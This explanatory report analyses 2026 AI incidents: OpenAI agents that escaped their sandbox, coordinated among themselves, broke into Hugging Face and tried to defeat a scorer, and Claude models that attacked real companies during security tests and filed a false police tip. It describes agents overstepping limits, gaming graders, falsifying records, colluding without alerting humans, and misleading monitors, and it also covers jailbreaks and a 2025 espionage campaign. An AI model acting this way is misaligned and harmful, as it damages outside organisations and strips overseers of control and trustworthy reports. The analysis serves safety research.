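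Hugging Face had to investigate the break-in without some of the best tools. According to The Record, usage policies blocked its forensic work, so its staff turned to an open-weight model. OpenAI had switched off the same kinds of safeguards for the agents that broke in, and it later gave Hugging Face access to its models without the restrictive filters.

OpenAI discovered its role indirectly. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later was about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems. While investigating that attack, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the break-in.

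### What made the agents persist

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one from the rest:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

Many of these tasks may have no legitimate solution. ExploitGym estimates that the intended flaw is unusable in roughly 30–40% of the target programs. If that also holds for 30% of the tasks, about 270 can't be solved legitimately. Models had at some point produced correct answers to all but 198 tasks, so in that case they must have answered at least 70 of them some other way. OpenAI's scorer would have counted those answers as successes, because it checked only whether the retrieved text was right.

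OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, which helps explain why its agents broke in instead of giving up when a task was difficult. The longer they reasoned, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox and find the message board.

Training had also rewarded them for exceeding their intended limits. In one training task, an agent had to set a particular time on a social media post, but the interface had no way to do so. The agent searched its surroundings, discovered that it had much more access than OpenAI intended, changed the time and earned the reward. Another agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into where the original was stored, copied it and was also rewarded. OpenAI later found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

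In Cotra's terms, an honest attempt at a broken task earns nothing, so any trick that sometimes works is an improvement. Suppose that stopping earns *s* points, while a forbidden workaround earns 1 point with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The workaround pays better on average whenever

*p* > *s*.

If *s* is zero, even a trick that works once in a thousand attempts has a higher expected reward than stopping. OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely. If stopping earned 0.3 points, a workaround would have to succeed more than 30% of the time to be worthwhile. But a model would then gain by abandoning any valid task it had less than a 30% chance of solving. To avoid this, the grader must reward stopping only on tasks that are really impossible, and ExploitGym's creators could not always tell which those were.

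Cooperation spread in a similar way. OpenAI trains some models to share work through an official tool, and it believes they generalised from this to sharing through improvised channels. During one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply.

The agents also accepted instructions from one another too readily. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as though someone with authority had approved.

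Several of the factors behind the incident were routine, though their exact combination may be rare. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", but it also says that the scale of its training runs makes it difficult to ensure that every task works as intended. METR also notes that agents at other companies have set up improvised message boards.

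### Stealing answers or fooling the scorer

OpenAI's technical report describes the attack mainly as a search for solutions, but METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent.

| Motive that the agents expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
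| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When required to assign each agent one main motive, the same system classified about 60% as interested in the scorer and about 30% as interested in solutions or records. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely. The motives could also overlap, since an agent might want records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

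OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account from the same day, partly reconciles the two views. It lists looking up solutions as a primary reason for the attack, but adds that many agents had already had the right answer for days and kept attacking. In a summary with the same title as METR's report, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked on every task.

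The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check that they had used the intended flaw, so they didn't think the right answer was enough. OpenAI's version had no such check. The agents could have handed in their answers and received full marks, but they spent days trying to defeat the check they expected.

The agents already had answers and wanted to make them look legitimate. Keeping the solutions secret would have removed most of the temptation only if the agents had just wanted solutions. A stricter scorer might have given them more to attack. Magma had the same difficulty when it improved its raters. The episode also resembles the experiments by Højmark and colleagues, in which a model's behaviour changed with its beliefs about the grader, though here the agents formed the belief themselves.

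A desire for reward doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the others. Many of these volunteers thought they had already ruined their chances by seeing the answer, and so had little left to lose. One of them reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Others gave help that brought them no apparent benefit.

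Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another rejected the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. But these concerns rarely stopped the attack itself. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned that the task was impossible and that other agents were already taking part in the attack.

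None of the agents alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so. Boaz Barak hopes that AI systems can monitor one another. The incident didn't test his proposal directly, because these agents weren't instructed to act as monitors, but it suggests that developers can't count on agents to report their peers unprompted.

### How much the investigators could see

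Three investigators from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but they used about $400,000 worth of computing credits it supplied. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, and OpenAI chose the period to review, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts they read came from the final week of that period.

Those terms excluded much of what an outsider would want to know. The investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also did not assess how effective OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were. They had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it removed some context about how it had trained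 the model. METR says that, apart from redactions it points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, also drew attention to what OpenAI had still not disclosed.

The investigators first worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated held roughly 30% of the agents' attack-related messages. On the third visit they received enough transcripts to cover over 90% of the activity on the board, and only then learned that some agents had falsified parts of their own records. They found such falsification in at least 96 transcripts, always as small and obvious tests.

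Even with a fuller set of transcripts, nobody could read them all, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, though it was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious or deceptive.

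This matters most for the finding that agents tried to fool the automated scorer but very rarely tried to deceive people, because a sympathetic analyst could easily have overlooked such deception. The main facts about the attack are better supported, since they also rest on messages, server records and Hugging Face's own investigation. METR also disclosed that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says this influenced some judgement calls in drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

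In September, *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story published by CNA, reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and searched the site for vulnerabilities as early as May, outside the agreed dates. The story cited researchers who had reviewed the activity.

OpenAI had already acknowledged part of this in its technical report, which described agents using exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face on 26 May. OpenAI said this happened during unrelated research and had no known connection to the July attack. The new finding that agents had also looked for weaknesses makes the May episode more similar to the July one. Even if the two had no direct link, OpenAI's agents had misused Hugging Face's site almost seven weeks before they broke into it.

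### OpenAI's repairs and two reassuring claims

OpenAI shut down the research model and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI also tightened its sandboxes, cut back internet access, and began requiring monitors to read the chain of thought of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

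OpenAI also changed its rules for responding to alerts. It now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. Unlike the company in Holden Karnofsky's story, OpenAI now puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Had the rule been in place on 27 June, it might well have halted the test.

To reassure its customers, OpenAI also reports that in an evaluation it built after the incident, models' tendency to break into infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's production set-up and instructions. This is relevant to GPT-5.6 Sol, which people use in those conditions. But the experiments were preliminary, OpenAI ran them itself, and "can" doesn't specify how large the reduction usually is.

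A hundredfold reduction would also leave some risk when a company runs so many agents. It would have cut the 700 attackers to about seven. This is only a rough estimate, because the agents recruited one another, and with far fewer willing agents the group might never have formed. But a single agent found the credentials that hundreds of others used. The hundredfold figure is also a poor guide to future tests of full capability, for which developers deliberately remove some of these protections.

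OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The timing is plausible, because the agents had a new message board on 8 July and first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and their written reasoning was often explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour, so their success on the same incident is weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

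The number of false alarms also matters, and neither of OpenAI's accounts includes it. If a company ran 30,000 agents and its monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would receive 30 false alerts and have half an hour to resolve each severe one. They might soon start dismissing alerts. The monitors also depend on models continuing to write down their plans, and the UK AI Security Institute's findings give reason to doubt that they will.

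An alert helps only if someone acts on it. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the breach, but OpenAI had no rule at the time that required its staff to stop the test.

### Whether OpenAI had been careful

OpenAI was testing its models, as a careful developer should, and had tried to isolate the agents. The agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in another company's software, which any developer might have missed. If OpenAI had stopped the tests at the first sign of trouble, the incident would be a good example of careful development that went wrong.

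OpenAI's response to the warnings is harder to defend. A team saw unauthorised communication and internet access in May, and responders saw the message board again in June. In July the company discovered that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service, and it resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in its shorter account that they "should have".

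The need to measure full capability also justified omitting only some of the safeguards. A filter that blocks help with cyberattacks would have spoiled the test, so OpenAI had to switch it off. But a monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning and alerts staff would not have affected the result. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. Leaving them out was careless, since using them would not have required any new research.

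OpenAI acted much more responsibly once it knew what had happened. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day, delayed valuable research, and gave outsiders more material than they had first expected. It now calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported alarm in Congress and predicted that the findings would strengthen calls for federal oversight. The incident gives those calls some support, because the company deciding whether to stop the tests stood to lose time and money by stopping them.

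### Why the harm stayed limited

The incident was far below any common threshold for a catastrophe. Neither main account describes any injuries, and OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. The agents were trying to pass a test, and Hugging Face had little that could help them. The main coordinator on the message board seemed to lose interest when the search found nothing useful.

The agents could have done much more damage. They had credentials for databases, code and cloud services at a company whose files many other developers download. One agent noticed that it could reboot or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back because of the ethical risk. Agents also proposed a change to the company's private code and set off an automated process that ran it, but the change never reached the company's products.

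Chance may also have helped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. The investigators suspect an outside process ended their runs, but don't know which one. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so it can't have stopped the agents in response. Activity had already fallen considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

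Some of the tools that the agents produced during the attack on Hugging Face remained after it ended. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found access keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator control of an OpenAI service. Agents had likewise gone back to building a message board after the previous one was erased in early July.

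OpenAI could still stop the agents because the models were running on its own computers, unlike Sable's escaped copies. OpenAI's technical report describes no theft of model weights. But by the time staff began stopping the tests on 19 July, agents had administrator control of a research cluster and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

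## Test agents that mistook real systems for simulated ones

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July 2026 it began searching the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found the next day, in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of an organisation unrelated to the test. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

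### Four break-ins that nobody noticed

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside security firm, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The instructions also didn't identify which systems belonged to the exercise.

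| Model | Effect on outsiders | When Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Took a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account | 24 July |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | 24 July |
| Internal research model | Broke into one company's systems, then stopped when it recognised the company as real | 24 July |
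| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took administrator control of an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | August, about seven months afterwards |

The earliest of the first three cases dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. The July search missed the fourth case because it didn't include a batch of transcripts that staff found while gathering records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

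The harm was small, partly through luck. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to security companies, which install new packages to inspect them. The public registry removed the package within an hour. Mythos 5 had not planned for either outcome.

Other developers had similar incidents. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May during an exercise that Irregular ran. The fictional target shared its name with a real company, and again the internet connection was open by mistake. Irregular said it had notified the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents publicly on 18 September. According to CNN, Meta had confirmed in August that one of its models entered another company's systems during a test.

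Irregular told Sabin that the security problems behind the Gemini incidents had also caused incidents with other developers' models. One supplier's mistakes had therefore affected several companies. Outside testers can catch what a developer overlooks, but they protect the industry less when many developers hire the same ones.

Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported Google's position that the incidents did no damage and were not a case of misalignment. Anthropic had said something similar about its own incidents in July but later changed its mind.

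### Why Anthropic changed its judgement

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it attacked were simulated. By 9 September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said about its own beliefs. It found that the models' reasoning was biased, because they read evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they were reckless, because they kept pursuing the task even when this could do harm.

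The best evidence of bias comes from an experiment on Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the computer output from the incident, one piece at a time, and asked whether each piece came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the output to be real. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognised only about 1% as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest was real.

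A second experiment suggests that Mythos 5 was reckless. Anthropic replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. In about 88% of these replays, the model wrote that its target might be real, up from 11%. It still kept acting outside the exercise in about 45% of them, roughly as often as before. It abandoned its method of publishing the package only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

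Reminders also lost their effect quickly. When Anthropic inserted an instruction to touch only the systems named in the task, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90% of replays. When the model had taken three more turns after the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. A warning at the start of a run lasting many hours may have little effect by the end.

These results also weaken a reassuring point Anthropic made in July, that its most recent model, the internal research model, was the only one to stop without prompting. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping, but if the chances are not independent, it might never stop.

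The models made different mistakes. Opus 4.7 knew it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company had agreed to take part. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated, and treated the machines it found as part of the exercise. Further evidence that the target was real made no difference to Opus 4.7. A notice forbidding access cut its rate of engaging with the real site from about 69% to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. A clear list of permitted targets might have prevented Opus 4.7's break-in.

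Three of the four incidents happened after the intended task had failed. Opus 4.7 couldn't find the hidden text, the research model's target shut down automatically, and the Opus 4.6 version accidentally made its target unreachable. That last model tried to give up eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's software kept the run going. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run with a permitted way to quit, the model always quit soon after losing its target. Many of OpenAI's agents had also faced tasks with no legitimate solution.

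Anthropic found no sign that the models coordinated with other agents, pursued aims of their own or tried to conceal evidence of their actions. But the models may not always have been candid in what they wrote. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that operators wouldn't read the reply, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic considers this effect modest.

A model's biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the model doesn't intend to deceive it. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. It flagged about half when it reviewed the transcripts without that reasoning. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block attempts to leave a sandbox as they happen, caught the behaviour.

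### How artificial training could cause the mistake

Anthropic suspects that training in simulations makes models assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. This would be reasonable up to a point. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 environments a model encounters are simulated, and it then sees a sign that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds that its surroundings are real become

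(1 / 999) × 100 ≈ 1 / 10.

The model should still consider a simulation ten times as likely as reality. A second, independent sign of the same strength would reverse the odds to about ten to one in favour of reality. A strong starting assumption can therefore excuse an early mistake, but not one that persists through hundreds of observations. Mythos 5 kept its assumption by explaining away each new sign of reality. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

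Even a model that sincerely thinks its target is probably simulated has reason not to attack. Suppose it puts the chance that the target is real at 5%, and the attack is useful only if the target is simulated. The expected harm then outweighs the expected benefit if harming a real company would be more than 19 times as bad as completing the exercise would be good. In one replay, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it was continuing, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2% instead of stopping.

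The evidence for the training explanation is incomplete. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by saying, correctly, that a website or application was fake. But the behaviour became less common as training continued, which would be unexpected if training was rewarding it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

Anthropic identified a decision that probably made matters worse. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and one version's training included tasks where the model faced a legitimate obstacle and earned reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because staff found it more usable and its slightly worse alignment results were within the normal variation between runs. It now calls leaving out those tasks a mistake. In a later experiment, extra training on this kind of task reduced the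 median score for biased reasoning from 6 to 2 on a ten-point scale, while the released model scored 4.

### A false tip to the police

Models can also do harm on the internet when their testers have deliberately given them access. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models running commands on outside servers, submitting a sensitive form, reaching restricted data and getting round limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

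Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and included a police tip form. On 18 July, Claude filled in the form, claiming to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of a suspect.

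Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A list of forbidden actions protects only against the actions its writers thought of, and submitting an ordinary form on a random web page can place an order, file a complaint or provide evidence in a murder case.

The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

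### What the later tests can show

After the break-ins, Anthropic built tests simulating the situations that led to them. One test recreated a capture-the-flag exercise that a model could solve only by going outside its limits. Another gave models coding tasks they couldn't finish without probing or crossing the edge of a sandbox.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action in the capture-the-flag test | Tried to leave the sandbox in the coding test |
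|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on both tests, but the ranking of the four models differed between the tests. Sonnet 4.6 was the worst at staying in its sandbox but had the lowest rate of severe harm in the other test. The percentages describe situations that Anthropic designed to tempt a model, and nobody knows how often comparable situations arise in real use.

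Newer models did better still in a separate test. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The roughly twelvefold fall since Mythos 5 is good evidence that behaviour in this test has improved. The gap between the two newer models is too small to rank them without knowing how many scenarios each faced.

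The test doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 would misbehave outside it. If 1,000 agents met similar temptations in real work and behaved as they did in the test, about 31 would misbehave, but in practice they could behave better or worse. Mythos 5.2 also says it suspects it is being tested more often than other recent Claude models do. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to another set of Anthropic's tests, in which an analysis of the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. Anthropic said little about whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse.

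Anthropic's replicas raise the possibility that models behave worse when they know they are being tested, the opposite of the usual worry. In the capture-the-flag test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results considerably, and telling it a false purpose made them worse.

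A low rate of bad behaviour in a test may therefore understate the risk from one model and overstate it from another. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. To interpret the 3.1%, a developer would need to vary what the model believes about the sandbox and see whether the rate changes.

### The trade-off between realistic and safe tests

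Using real websites and companies makes a test more informative, because a model has less reason to treat it as a game, but it also means that a mistake can hurt someone. In August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a cybersecurity test for which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting harm.

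Careful developers run many tests, which gives rare mistakes more chances to occur. If one run in 10,000 had an open internet connection by mistake, 141,000 runs would include about 14 with access to real systems. A model that did something harmful in 30% of those runs would cause about four incidents. Both rates are assumed for illustration.

Sealing every test reduces that danger but makes the tests more artificial. If Anthropic's suspicion about training is right, a model trained only in simulations could become more inclined to dismiss the real world as another simulation. Testing alone wouldn't cause this, because it doesn't change a model's weights, but developers often use similar environments for training.

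Developers can ease the conflict by testing ability and conduct separately. To learn whether a model can break into a computer, they can tell it that it is in an exercise, list the permitted targets and isolate the network. Conduct is harder to test because the model has to think that its actions might have real consequences. Using an imitation of the internet would avoid harm to outsiders, but it is difficult to build one that a capable model can't recognise. Anthropic says that its simulated messages may reveal the simulation because they read as though an AI wrote them.

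Anthropic's published principles for Claude suggest another solution, which is for a model to act as though the consequences may be real even when it suspects a test. A model that reliably did this would be safer when isolation failed, and its test results would better reflect how it behaves in real use. But it might also hold back in a cybersecurity exercise and appear less capable than it is, unless the testers clearly permitted it to attack particular machines. The developer would then have to describe those machines to the model accurately.

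## Misuse of a model that has safeguards

Telling a model exactly which machines it may attack makes a security test safer, but an attacker can falsely claim the same permission. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers had got Claude to carry out much of an espionage campaign by telling it they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

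Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The hackers ran many copies of Claude at once through Claude Code. People chose the targets, and Claude surveyed the networks, looked for weaknesses, exploited them and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person had to approve the start of an attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. At the busiest times it made several requests a second, far more than people could have made.

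That percentage depends on what one counts. In one stage that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied about 3–5% of the working time in these examples, but they made a much larger share of the important choices, including the decision to attack.

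Some outside experts doubted Anthropic's account of how independently the model had worked. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported both alarm and scepticism. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, critics thought the company had probably inflated the claim and played down the human role. Anthropic could see only how the hackers used Claude, so its estimate may leave out work they did elsewhere.

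Claude was also unreliable. It often overstated its findings, reported credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. They relied mostly on standard open-source security tools, so Claude mainly contributed labour rather than new techniques. A state could have hired more people instead. The saved labour would matter more to a group that couldn't afford a team of skilled hackers.

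Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse such work. That training failed because the hackers lied about their purpose and because each request looked legitimate on its own. The sustained activity eventually exposed the campaign. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing it, banning accounts as it found them and notifying victims and the authorities. But the hackers had apparently given other teams continuing access to some networks, and banning accounts could not remove that access.

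### Refusals, classifiers, account checks and restricted access

The campaign shows why developers don't rely on refusal training alone. A model trained to refuse harmful requests stops many casual attempts at misuse, but its decision to refuse can be based only on the information it is given. Developers therefore add classifiers that can stop the main model from answering.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. Anthropic sent flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on many kinds of request. The UK AI Security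 Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

A thousand hours without success is encouraging, but it still allows for a fair number of failures. If testers find jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is

e^(−1000λ).

That chance falls to 5% when λ is about 0.003, or one jailbreak every 333 hours. The test is therefore consistent with a slightly lower rate, at which attackers as skilled as the testers would find about 30 jailbreaks in a combined 10,000 hours.

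On 12 June, days after the launch, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a jailbreak technique had prompted the controls. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If it blocked exactly 99% and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Blocking individual requests therefore works best when the company also detects users who make repeated attempts.

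Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models so that it can investigate attacks spread over many requests, such as the 2025 campaign. It says it logs every time an employee looks at these data and doesn't train models on them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a planned alternative for businesses, in which automated monitoring would run on data stored in the customer's own systems. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Classifiers can still block these customers' requests, but Anthropic would have less evidence for reconstructing an attack.

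### One model with two sets of safeguards

The last layer restricts who can use a model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the two products as the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes.

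This arrangement lets Anthropic adjust the safeguards without training another model, and give a hospital's security team abilities that it withholds from a stranger. But Fable is only as safe as those safeguards, because a user who got past all of them would have the abilities of Mythos.

Anthropic has to protect its less restricted models too. On one cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards removed. On a test of protein design, the scores were 85.1% and 82.6%. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work, so a widely used product already has abilities close to those of Mythos. For this reason, in most Claude applications, Fable's safeguards send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, rather than to Opus 5.5.

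Broad filters also interrupt honest users. Suppose that one in 100,000 biology conversations is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Among ten million conversations, it would catch 99 malicious ones and interrupt about 100,000 harmless ones. Fable 5 at first handed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut these blocks by about 85% in August but continued to bar work with both good and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. If nearly all the removed blocks were false alarms, the change reduced safety very little. The 85% figure isn't enough to show this, because it measures the drop in interruptions rather than the number of dangerous requests that got through.

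### How much AI helps a novice in biology

The case for such strict filters depends on uplift. The 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes uplift as AI's ability to make complex research faster and less dependent on human expertise. Trials usually measure it by comparing people who have AI and the internet with people who have only the internet. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find provides no uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

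Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest laboratory trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave a randomly chosen half access to leading models, without safety classifiers, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks representing parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. The main question was how many people would complete three core tasks, the first of which was growing cells.

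| Result or expectation | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| What the researchers had assumed when planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| What experts and forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% |

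So few people finished that the trial provided little evidence on the main question, with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have helped somewhat or even slightly hindered people, but a large benefit is unlikely. People with AI did get further, with more of them completing each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner.

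Participants in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text doesn't. Models often gave wrong answers on the DNA assembly task, and novices had little ability to notice the errors. The trial was also simpler than the real problem, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the tasks into one project.

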